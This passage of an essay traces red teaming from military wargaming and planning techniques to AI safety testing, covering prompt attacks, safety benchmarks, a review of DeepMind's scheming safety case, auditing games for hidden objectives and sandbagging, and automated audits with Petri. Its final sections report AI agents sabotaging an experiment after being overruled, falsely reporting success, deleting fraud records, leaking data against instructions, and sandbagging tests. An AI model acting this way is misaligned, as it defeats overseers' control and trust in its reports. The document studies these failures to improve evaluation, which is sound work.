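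Finally, a red cell plays the opponent. The ministry recommends a small team that works in a separate place and has no secret information about blue's intentions. It should include people who understand the enemy's politics, economy, culture, technology and law. They start from the enemy's circumstances, beliefs, motives and values, and work out what these would lead it to do. In this case, red has few aircraft left, believes blue will give up if the operation drags on, and wants to avoid killing civilians in the port. Paying the tug crews to leave could prolong the operation without using aircraft or killing civilians.

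The handbook uses Pearl Harbor to show the danger of skipping this step. American officials knew that Japanese leaders thought a war with the United States would be risky and probably unwinnable. The officials concluded that Japan would not attack, because they would not have attacked in that position.

All five techniques reveal the need for tugs here because the example is arranged that way. In practice, a red cell brings in other people, while a staff can use the other four techniques alone. When it does, Schelling's theorem still applies. If nobody on the staff knows that large ships need tugs, they are unlikely to discover it by writing lists.

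### What experiments say about the techniques

Psychologists have tested some of these techniques, mostly with students and short tasks. The best-known figure is for the premortem. Gary Klein, the psychologist who devised it, wrote in 2007 that it made people 30% better at *correctly* identifying the reasons for an outcome, and cited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

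Collins points out in *The premortem* that Mitchell and her colleagues found people produced about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. They did not assess whether the reasons were any good. A staff that would normally list ten reasons for failure, two of them serious, might list thirteen this way. The extra three could include another serious one, or they could all be padding.

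The evidence that premortems reduce confidence is better. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 178 students judged a plan for handling a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence more than other ways of criticising the plan did. That helps if people were too confident, as planners often are. But a technique that lowered confidence in every plan equally would not help planners tell a good plan from a bad one.

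Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports that people who imagined failing tended to blame bad luck, the weather and other things outside their control rather than their own skill or effort. A military staff running a premortem might similarly fill its list of causes with storms and enemy luck. The British instruction to trace each failure back to a decision in the plan could counter this, but it may also lead teams to drop real dangers that their decisions didn't cause.

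Devil's advocacy has been studied for longer. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), Charles Schwenk's review of earlier experiments, found that it generally led to better decisions than expert advice alone. Sincere disagreement seems to work better still. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, compared people who held a minority view with people who had been assigned one. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with an assigned advocate, even one who happened to believe the position. In a related experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate thought of more arguments for what they already believed, which is close to the false confidence the British ministry worries about.

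These results raise doubts about the red team mindset. A staff that takes turns playing devil's advocate is using the weaker form of dissent, and the advocates have to keep working with the colleagues they criticize. A commander would probably do better to find an officer who already thinks the plan is bad and ask why. Sincere dissenters can still be wrong, however, as Team B's members were about most of the weapons.

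Both handbooks also teach the analysis of competing hypotheses, a CIA method for choosing between explanations. Suppose the tug crews have disappeared and the navy wants to know whether the enemy paid them or they are on strike. Analysts make a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. They put a tick where the evidence fits an explanation and a cross where it conflicts, then favour the explanation with the fewest crosses. The aim is to stop people from collecting only evidence that supports their first idea.

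Counting crosses throws away useful information. Suppose two independent reports each had a 90% chance of appearing if the enemy paid the crews, and a 30% chance if they went on strike. Both reports fit both explanations, so the table shows a tie. But each report should triple the odds that the enemy paid:

(0.9 ÷ 0.3) × (0.9 ÷ 0.3) = 9

Together they multiply the odds of bribery over a strike by nine. The British version lets analysts mark strong evidence with double ticks or crosses, which helps a little.

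Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested analysis of competing hypotheses in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019). They randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to work with or without the method on a problem for which the researchers could calculate the right probabilities. The analysts trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and the method may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate. A study of fifty people and one problem cannot show whether the method works in general, but intelligence agencies had taught it for years without much evidence that it did.

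The best results come from playing the opponent, provided that people act out the role and don't just imagine it. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong asked people to predict decisions in nine real conflicts by imagining themselves in the place of those involved. Naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and other students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. But when groups of students took the roles and dealt with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

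This large difference supports the idea behind a red cell much better than most of the evidence for red teaming does. It also suggests that an officer who sits at a desk trying to think like the enemy may be wasting time. However, participants chose from a short list of possible decisions. The experiments show that role-play can help people pick the right option, but they could not test whether it finds options that nobody has listed.

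### What a single game can show

Robert Rubel, who ran wargaming at the Naval War College, argued in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that a game can show how the parts of a military problem affect one another but cannot predict a war. Anyone who applies a game's lessons has to judge how closely the real situation resembles the game. The port game would show that landing supplies depends on tugs, but not that a particular enemy will attack them.

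In *Why Wargaming Works* (2011), Peter Perla and Ed McGrady compared games to stories. Players make decisions and live with the results, so they remember a game as an experience, and it may change their minds more than a report would. Perla and McGrady thought this happened "for good or ill". The officers who played Japan at Newport learned something true about the Pacific this way, but a commander who wins a scripted game may be just as convinced by it, because winning feels much the same whether or not the controllers arranged it.

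Stephen Downes-Martin argued in *Adjudication* (2013) that the controllers who rule on results in high-level games are players too, and often the most powerful ones. They choose which consequences to emphasise, and may steer the game towards what they think the sponsor needs. He wanted analysts to study controllers' decisions along with everyone else's. A sponsor who knows that controllers reduced the losses from a missile strike to four ships can at least ask what would have happened without that change.

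A two-week game contains thousands of decisions, but it counts as only one observation of whether a plan works, because the decisions are not independent. If red sinks a carrier on Monday, blue's decisions on Tuesday depend on that loss. The same players and controllers also make all the decisions, under the same assumptions.

Suppose blue wins every one of n independent games. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time is:

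highest failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After one win, the 95% upper confidence bound on Blue's chance of losing is 95%, so even a terrible plan could have produced the result. After ten straight wins, the bound is 26%. Blue would need 59 straight wins to bring it down to 5%, and no armed force plays a major game 59 times. The calculation also assumes that the games are independent, but repeated games usually share players, controllers and mistakes, so they provide less evidence than it implies.

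A single defeat is equally weak evidence of how often a plan would fail, but the navy can investigate the flaw it exposed without playing again, for example by phoning the port to ask who employs the tug crews. In *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* (Gordon, 2023), Becca Wasser, who ran the wargaming programme at CNAS, similarly advised officials to pair the results of games with other research.

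### The 2023 official review

If one game is one observation, armed forces can learn much more by comparing games. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined wargame records from 2017 to 2021 in *Defense Analysis* (2023) and found that the Pentagon made such comparisons difficult. Its organisations stored results in separate systems that did not share data, and nobody kept a common calendar of upcoming games. A staff could easily repeat a game without knowing that another staff had already found the plan's main weakness.

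GAO also found that none of the armed services had standard training or qualifications for the people who ran games or played red. The Pentagon bought many of its games from contractors and research centres, but had not assessed the risks of depending on them. GAO identified thirteen principles that military organisations commonly use to judge the quality of a game. Practitioners agree on these principles, but following them may or may not make games more accurate.

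The Pentagon accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations and had carried out three by 2026. The navy set qualifications for the people who direct, design and analyse games, made intelligence support available to red cells, and created a two-week introductory course. The air force and the Space Force set training standards for their wargamers. The army said it planned to offer a course for red cells only if it received more money.

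The recommendations on sharing results were still open. The Pentagon had paid for a study of how to manage its wargame records, but as of December 2025 it had given GAO no update. This is the more serious gap because, while better training may improve each game, nobody can check whether games run by trained staff give better warnings unless the records are shared.

### How well supported are the six rules?

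Anderson and Dilegge drew six rules from Millennium Challenge in their 2015 article for War on the Rocks. They based the rules on experience, but some have other support.

| Rule | Main support |
|---|---|
| Do not combine a seminar game, an experiment and a live exercise | One expensive failure, and the need to control conditions in an experiment |
| Do not let people run a game that tests their own concept | Conflict of interest, and the controllers' rulings in 2002 |
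| Do not let the concept's authors analyse the results | Conflict of interest, and the claims of success in 2002 |
| Never claim that one game has validated anything | Arithmetic |
| Make a major game part of a programme lasting at least a year | Experience |
| Beware of contractors who work for the concept's developers, and of people promoting pet projects | Experience, and conflict of interest |

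The rule against claiming validation is the strongest, because it would hold even if Millennium Challenge had gone perfectly. Anderson and Dilegge allow that a series of games may discredit a very bad concept, which fits the idea that a loss can be stronger evidence about a concept than a win. They think nobody should say "validated" until after the war is won. Even that standard is a little too loose, since winning a war doesn't prove that every idea behind the victory was sound.

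It is also sensible to keep a concept's authors away from the rulings, but this could make the game worse if the controllers then misunderstand the concept. The Defense Science Board wanted plenty of contact between red and blue for this reason. The authors could explain how their concept works before play begins and leave the rulings to someone else.

A year-long programme gives people time to find problems but doesn't ensure that they act on them. Millennium Challenge had two years of preparation, but if Anderson and Dilegge are right, the command still ignored its own rehearsal. A programme's length probably matters less than whether someone outside it can stop it after a bad result.

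The way wargamers choose their examples is also a problem. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* argues that advice for sponsors relies too much on a few famous games, with Millennium Challenge as the warning and the Newport games as the model. Anderson and Dilegge use both, and add the German games that helped to refine the invasion of France in 1940. Japan's navy also gamed its plans before losing at Midway, so anyone who studies only the games that preceded victories will tend to overrate gaming.

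Much of the handbooks' practical advice rests on experience alone. The UK Ministry of Defence considers six the ideal size for a red team but cites no experiment for the number. Experiments give more support to having people act out both sides and to listening to sincere dissenters, although neither has been tested much on real military plans.

Red teams could collect better evidence themselves. The Defense Science Board found that the US Air Force's red team claimed a success when its data changed a development plan or a purchase. That measures influence, so a persuasive but mistaken team would score well. If the team also recorded each warning before the outcome was known and later checked which ones came true, its sponsors could see whether they had been right to listen to it.

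## How AI developers adopted red teaming, and what their tests cover

In February 2017, specialists in AI, computer security, drones and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might deliberately misuse AI. A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) suggested that AI researchers borrow several practices from computer security, including red teaming. Its 26 authors included staff of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT.

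They took the idea from the armed forces and computer security, where red teams attack their own organisation's systems. They thought it would be especially useful for studying AI-assisted hacking and for finding inputs that fool a machine-learning system, such as a slightly altered image that a program mislabels. Researchers had published many theoretical papers on fooling such systems but only just begun to test working ones systematically.

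An appendix listed questions for other researchers. What could they learn from earlier red teams? Could a red team find most of the serious weaknesses, or were there too many ways to attack? Who should run the exercises, and what would make organisations act on the results? The armed forces had decades of experience with all these problems, but AI developers soon adopted red teaming on a large scale without answering these questions.

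### The growth of prompt attacks

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, "red teaming" in AI came to mean mainly writing prompts that make a model produce something harmful. Less than a year later, the hacking conference DEF CON held the largest such exercise up to that time. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers to find out what the term covered. The exercises tested models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and models at DEF CON. Some developers recruited experts, some hired crowdworkers, and some used one language model to attack another. In 42 of the papers, people and AI together produced large numbers of prompts or test cases. Another 28 described attacks on a particular weak point, such as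 poor support for a language. In 20, people tested models by hand, and in 14 a program kept altering a prompt until the attack succeeded.

In one exercise, crowdworkers produced 38,961 attacks. They generally had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Harms that were harder to produce may have gone untested. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many different weaknesses the testers looked for.

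All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led a developer to withhold a model. One reason, Feffer and colleagues suggested, is that a developer's own staff may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to enforce it. They concluded that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

That criticism treats the policy debate fairly but is a little too harsh on the exercises. In every case, red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Developers could also fix a fault without cancelling the release, though they published so little about their fixes that outsiders often couldn't tell whether they had worked. The criticism relied on public reports, so developers may have done better work in private.

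### What prompt testing left out

People who test AI models with prompts kept the adversarial approach of military red teaming, but often dropped its practice of challenging a plan before anyone carries it out. This is the main criticism in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. By the time testers receive a model, the developer has decided what to build and why, and has spent most of the money.

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to decide which callers need an ambulance. Testers who prompt the chatbot can find out whether it gives dangerous advice. A red team that reviewed the proposal a year earlier might ask whether the hospital needs AI for this, or whether nurses will lose their skill at judging calls. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends asking such questions at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement, and holding a premortem before development starts.

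Prompt testers also have less freedom than a red commander in free play. If their instructions list six kinds of harmful text, they may not report any others. When one language model attacks another, a classifier usually labels the offensive replies, and it may detect only the kinds in its training data. The experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, however, had more time and more freedom to set their own priorities.

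AI red teaming also often leaves out the opponent's aims. Van Riper's red force in Millennium Challenge wanted to keep American forces out of the Gulf, and it chose its weapons for that purpose. A crowdworker who asks a model for a bomb recipe doesn't want a bomb, and can stop as soon as the answer looks harmful. A real bomber would need to know whether the recipe worked, and would ask more questions if it didn't.

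If the broader form of red teaming covers every stage of a product's life and every effect on society, it becomes hard to distinguish from general risk management, and it needs funding. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also acknowledges that practices from computer security may not transfer well to AI, because models behave less predictably than ordinary software.

### The case for a cyber security standard

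Sinha, Grimes and colleagues argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of red teaming in computer security. Three of them had also worked on the 2024 critique. On this view, the relevant predecessors are teams like those the US National Security Agency formed in the 1980s to attack its own classified systems. Those teams were meant to imitate an attacker, so it would be odd to fault them for not asking whether the agency should have built the systems.

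Prompt testing falls short by this standard as well. Sinha and colleagues used an earlier literature review to compare 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams. All the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, but none described agreeing on the terms of the exercise beforehand, scanning the system for weaknesses, or attacking the ordinary software around the model. The cyber papers covered more of these stages, but none described an attack on an AI component.

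Real attackers look for the easiest way in. If a shop's chatbot can read customers' orders, a thief might try to trick the model, but would probably first check whether the database still has its default password. A team that tests only the model or only the database could miss one of these weaknesses.

Opponents of merging the two fields reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own methods. Many of its faults have no known fix, and even its developers often can't explain why a particular failure happened. Sinha and colleagues accept these differences but point out that computer security already deals with some faults that nobody can fully fix. They also accept that the usual methods don't quite fit a model that works against its own developers, and they compare such a model to a disloyal employee.

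Their proposal would bring back an opponent with goals and give it more freedom to choose how to attack. It would be less useful for finding harms that no attacker intends, such as nurses losing their skills, and it still starts from a system that someone has decided to build. Prompt testing can therefore be both an incomplete form of cyber red teaming and a poor substitute for challenging the plan.

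### What 210 safety benchmarks test

Much AI safety testing uses benchmarks, which are usually fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk each one tests and whether they understand it. The scheme is named after Donald Rumsfeld, who made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous in 2002.

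| Category | Aware of the risk? | Understand it? | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | 170 (81%) | Offensive text, tested with a standard list of prompts |
| Known unknowns | Yes | No | 33 (16%) | New ways around a model's safeguards |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | 5 (2%) | Failures on unfamiliar data, well studied elsewhere but rarely treated as a safety risk |
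| Unknown unknowns | No | No | 2 (1%) | Harmful behaviour that appears only when several models interact |

For one of the two benchmarks in the last row, Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write large numbers of test questions. The answers revealed unexpected habits, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The other benchmark, LLMArena, put several models together and recorded how they behaved.

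Of the 210 benchmarks in the study, 186 used fixed data and 143 examined only a single exchange with a model, although real conversations are often much longer. Only 72 included a statement of which risks they left out.

Yu and colleagues found the benchmarks by searching conference papers and preprints for the word "benchmark" together with a term such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". Two of the five authors tried out the sorting rules on ten items and discussed their disagreements. All five then divided up the benchmarks, and a second author checked each decision. After 160 benchmarks, further batches showed nothing new in kind, but the team continued to 210 to make sure.

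This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of weakness exist, but it does not produce a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for all benchmarks. The study describes its counts as indicative trends and does not report how often the coders agreed. The search would also have missed private tests and open-ended investigations that nobody called a benchmark, where surprises are more likely.

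More fundamentally, a test's category depends on when someone sorts it. Sycophancy may have surprised Perez and colleagues when they found it, but anyone who runs their questions today is testing for a known fault. A benchmark also has to specify what it scores, so hardly any could belong in the last row. The count of two therefore does not mean that AI researchers have made only two unexpected discoveries.

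The finding that familiar risks dominate is much better supported. Even if the coders had wrongly put thirty benchmarks in the first row, correcting the error would still leave two-thirds of the sample there.

### The people a threat model leaves out

A test can cover the right harms and still miss many of the people who suffer them. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) calls this the threat-model coverage gap, meaning the difference between the population a threat model is written for and the population that uses the system.

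Pulse oximeters are an example from medicine. They estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, and manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More trials on similar volunteers would have made the calibration more precise for them without revealing this error. Researchers had documented the error by 2005, but it persisted and hospitals kept using the devices.

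To look for a similar gap in AI, Gaikwad took 100 requests from HarmBench, a widely used English benchmark of harmful requests, and machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answered them in all six languages, and another model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Gaikwad dropped the 25 requests about copyright because they measured ability more than safety. For example, the model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba.

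On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English. In the other languages it gave 35 in 375 attempts, or 9.3%, ranging from five in Tagalog to eight each in Swahili and Bengali. The same requests appear in every language, so the 375 results are not independent. But even the Tagalog result alone is suggestive. Five requests produced unsafe answers in Tagalog and safe ones in English. If language made no difference, the chance that all five unsafe answers would be in Tagalog rather than English would be 1 in 32.

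The labels are a bigger worry because no native speaker checked them, and the labelling model may make more mistakes in Yoruba than in English. The experiment also used only one small model that is now well behind the frontier, so it shows that such a gap can exist but gives little idea of its size in current models.

Gaikwad also argues that automated attackers cannot close the gap because they search only the list of harms that people give them. The experiment supports only part of this. It kept the same harms and changed the language, and a translation program on a laptop found the failures in about two hours. A person had to think of trying Yoruba, but a program could easily work through every language it can translate. It would be less likely to find a local political insult that is on nobody's list, though someone who knows the country might recognise it at once.

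After release, developers can also learn from complaints about harms their tests missed, but this works best for people whose complaints reach the developers. According to Gaikwad, the main databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so fixes may go first to users whom the original tests already covered fairly well.

### Eleven tests of one trait

Developers sometimes combine test results into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, or covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model could do severe harm by scheming only if it both could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and how people are running it. Tests suggested that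 Gemini lacked these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers who spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. In nine of DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to do essentially the same thing, which was to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. In the other two, it had to repair a broken tool or find information in a log. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests.

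A model that was bad at editing files might fail all nine tests even if it understood its situation well. A model might also understand its situation and choose not to act. Nearly all the tests ran in a single session, so they could not show what a model might learn about its surroundings over weeks of use. The reviewers thought the results were moderate evidence that Gemini did not reliably do the things tested, and weak evidence that it would lack situational awareness in real use. They also thought that only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful evidence.

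Barrett and colleagues also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. Software errors have caused serious harm without any deception. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a programming error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

These were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how a scheming model would behave, and Knight Capital's loss was well below the billion dollars the reviewers used to define severe harm. But they show that one change with the right access can do enormous damage before anyone stops it. If a misaligned model could make such a change, DeepMind's threat model has a gap that more tests of stealth would not reveal.

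The reviewers questioned the argument in DeepMind's safety case as well as the test results, a part of military red teaming that prompt testers often leave out. They read the safety case separately before discussing it, to avoid groupthink. Their main handicap was limited contact with DeepMind. They could not tell whether the company had relied on the safety case when releasing Gemini or had published it only as research, so they judged it by the stricter standard. They praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and listing several weaknesses in its argument.

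### Adding tests and widening the threat model

Suppose a model has one serious flaw, and there is a 60% chance that the flaw falls within the developer's threat model. If it does, each independent test has a 20% chance of exposing it. With n tests:

chance of finding the flaw = 0.6 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

Three tests give a 29% chance, and eleven give 55%. A hundred tests give almost 60%, and adding more cannot raise the chance above 60%. If the eleven tests are slight variations of only three, the chance falls back to 29%, even though the report lists eleven.

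Suppose the developer widens the threat model so that it has an 80% chance of including the flaw. The same eleven tests must then cover more possible flaws, which might cut each one's chance of success from 20% to 15%. The chance of finding the flaw is still 67%, higher than a hundred tests of the narrower threat model would give. These numbers are invented. In practice nobody knows how much a threat model leaves out, so it is tempting to add tests instead, because they are easy to count.

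Still, there is a good reason to keep a test fixed. If last year's model failed 20 prompts out of 100 and this year's fails 5 out of 100 new ones, the model may be safer or the prompts may be easier. A developer can tell which only by giving both models the same prompts under the same conditions. For this reason, Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of the model, prompts and scoring rules, even though they criticize fixed benchmarks.

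A fixed test can rank two models without showing how much harm either would do. According to figures in the study's appendix, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of a benchmark's requests for sexual content and 85% of those involving violence or extremism. But in a large collection of real conversations, requests for sexual content were over seven times as common. Multiplying each failure rate by how often people make such requests gives an estimated failure on sexual content in about 1.2% of all queries, and on violence or extremism in about 0.12%. Fixed tests also become less reliable over time, because later models may have seen the questions during training.

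Testers can keep a fixed set of tests for comparing models and spend part of their time looking for failures those tests miss, provided they report the two results separately. When they find a new kind of failure, they can add a test for it to the next version of the fixed set and run the older models on that version too. This keeps the comparison fair, but it works only if the developer has kept the older models available.

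## Searching for model behaviour that nobody listed

When testers find no unfamiliar failures, an auditing game can help them judge how well they searched. One team trains a model to have a hidden property, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

### Games with a known answer

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an early game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even where those programs supposedly had faults, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate. Four teams then had three days to look for anything worrying and explain its cause. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only prompt the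 model and did not find it.

A single failure could reflect that team's skill as well as its access, but Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* suggests that access mattered. When AI auditors later played the same game, the most important tools were a search of the training data and interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model. Outside testers often have neither, so they would probably succeed less often than three times in four.

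The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later ran a harder game about sandbagging, or hiding one's true ability during a test. A developer who trusted a low score might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the game. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two that underperformed on some tests and three that were harmless. A blue team of similar size received the models and their test results. The red team could give any model odd habits to distract the blue team. To win, the blue team had to assign at least a 90% chance of sandbagging to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each harmless one, and support its accusations with evidence that a referee could follow.

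After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. In a second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than expected from coin tosses.

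In the second phase, training on a single correct answer from the test restored every sandbagging model to full performance. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But the method is useful to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do. Training on a different kind of task did not work, and Taylor and colleagues warn that their artificial sandbagging may be easier to remove than real sandbagging.

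A benchmark counts the failures that testers found. An auditing game also reveals how many there were to find:

miss rate = hidden problems missed ÷ hidden problems planted

false-alarm rate = harmless models accused ÷ harmless models examined

In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the blue team missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. Its accusations were, if anything, a sign that a model was harmless. Five models and one blue team are far too few to estimate miss or false-alarm rates for evaluators in general. Still, without the game, the team would have reported four suspect models and nobody could have corrected it.

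A red team has to imagine a hidden flaw before training a model to have it, so a good score shows only that searchers can find the kinds of flaws a red team thinks of. The score also depends heavily on which flaw the red team chooses. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained them all not to confess. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded in about 37% of runs using ordinary conversation and in just over half using the best tools.

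Flattery was easy to find because it appeared in nearly every answer. Another behaviour was to give enthusiastic feedback only to people who worked at Anthropic. The investigator missed this until it had the model write the user's side of the conversation as well, and the imaginary users began introducing themselves as Anthropic researchers. A behaviour was much easier to find if the model had learned it from documents describing it rather than from example conversations. A flaw that arises by accident could be easier or harder to find than one taught in either way.

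### How an automated audit works

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI auditor can start each run with no memory of the last, so researchers can compare tools over many runs. Developers also use automated auditors on new models, where nobody knows the answer. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, has taken over its development.

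A Petri audit runs as follows:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to explore. It might ask how a model reacts to evidence of wrongdoing in its employer's files.
2. The auditor, itself a language model, invents a company and its documents, and gives the model under test a routine job such as summarising them.
3. The model replies or tries to use a tool. The auditor makes up the tool's result and chooses its next move. It can also return to an earlier point and try something else.
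4. When the conversation ends, another language model acts as judge and scores it for traits such as deception and sycophancy.
5. A person reads the conversations with the most worrying scores and decides what to investigate next.

This is close to free play, since nobody writes the auditor's moves in advance. But the auditor does the white cell's job as well as red's. It attacks the model, runs the imaginary company, and decides what the model's actions achieve there, so a careless auditor can easily create test artefacts.

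Returning to an earlier point helps the auditor find failures but makes it harder to estimate how common they are, because the auditor can keep trying until something goes wrong. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) switched this feature off to simplify measurement. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that results can depend on the background material the auditor receives.

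People also still choose the seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the standard set from 111 seeds to 181, and advises researchers to draw ideas from real incidents, other people's studies and conversations with colleagues. Schelling's limit therefore applies to the list of seeds, although a broad seed lets the auditor and the model do things its writer did not foresee.

The same update made the tests more realistic to reduce evaluation awareness. For Claude models, signs of that awareness fell by a median of 47%. But the changes also surrounded opportunities for misbehaviour with so much dull material that some models missed those opportunities. A lower rate of misbehaviour in a realistic test may therefore mean only that the model didn't notice the opportunities to misbehave.

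### What the auditors found

In Petri's first trial, on 14 models, some of them tried to report their fictional employers to outsiders. Anthropic had seen Claude do this before, so researchers varied the details to learn why. Some models reported a company even when its "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water in the sea. Anthropic suspects they were partly following a familiar kind of story. Someone who tested only serious crimes could have mistaken the reporting for good moral judgement.

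An earlier auditor, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, found a behaviour further from any threat model during tests of Claude 4. Long, open-ended conversations tended to drift into expressions of gratitude and mystical language, a tendency Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor. It was unexpected, but nobody has shown that it does much harm.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes more serious failures, found by trying many scenarios in Petri and reading the results. In one scenario, managers at a research laboratory have overruled an AI agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the data the experiment needed with zeros, reported success, and admitted the change only when a manager asked direct questions.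 Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, and the remaining one did so once.

With 20 runs, the 95% interval for Gemini's rate of secret interference is about 34% to 74%. A model that never interfered secretly in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. The researchers developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini, so other models may look safer because nobody searched as hard for their weak points. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those and in four of the other eight, which is too small a difference to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour.

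Another scenario produced opposite failures. A company founder asks an agent to help hide a $35,000 payment from investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 deleted the record of the payment. In another, it secretly sent information from the founder's laptop to a lawyer, then warned investors after the founder had told it to stop. A scorer that checked only whether the model had helped with the fraud would probably have missed the second failure.

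Transluce, a nonprofit research group, starts its searches from a named behaviour. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to find varied prompts that would produce a chosen behaviour, such as a false statement. Later agents had to make their prompts realistic. According to Transluce's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, these agents found that ordinary-looking prompts could lead several publicly downloadable models to encourage self-harm. Developers had long known to test for advice about self-harm, but the agents showed that such innocent prompts could produce it.

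### How often automated auditors are wrong

Published results say much more about missed problems than about false alarms.

| Search | Planted problems found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, people, first phase | 1 of 2 sandbagging models | 3 of 3 harmless models |
| Anthropic, AI red-teaming agent | 7 of 10 behaviours | No rate given |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, AI using conversation only | About 37% of runs | No rate given |

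The last result is weaker than it looks, because the investigator could submit up to ten guesses and a run counted as a success if any of them was right, even if the other nine were wrong. Anthropic's red-teaming agent likewise produced many possibly worrying conversations, which a person then had to sort through.

Running more auditors helps less than one might hope. A single AI investigator solved the hidden-objective game in 13% of runs, often because it became fixed on an early theory. When Anthropic pooled the findings of many investigators, the figure rose to 42%. Four fully independent attempts would give about the same chance that at least one succeeds:

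1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43

The investigators probably repeated one another's mistakes, or the pooling process failed to recognise the right answer when one of them found it.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got the best results by combining an AI auditor, Petri, with a person. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations. A researcher with two hours to study the results identified all five models correctly, while the automated reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

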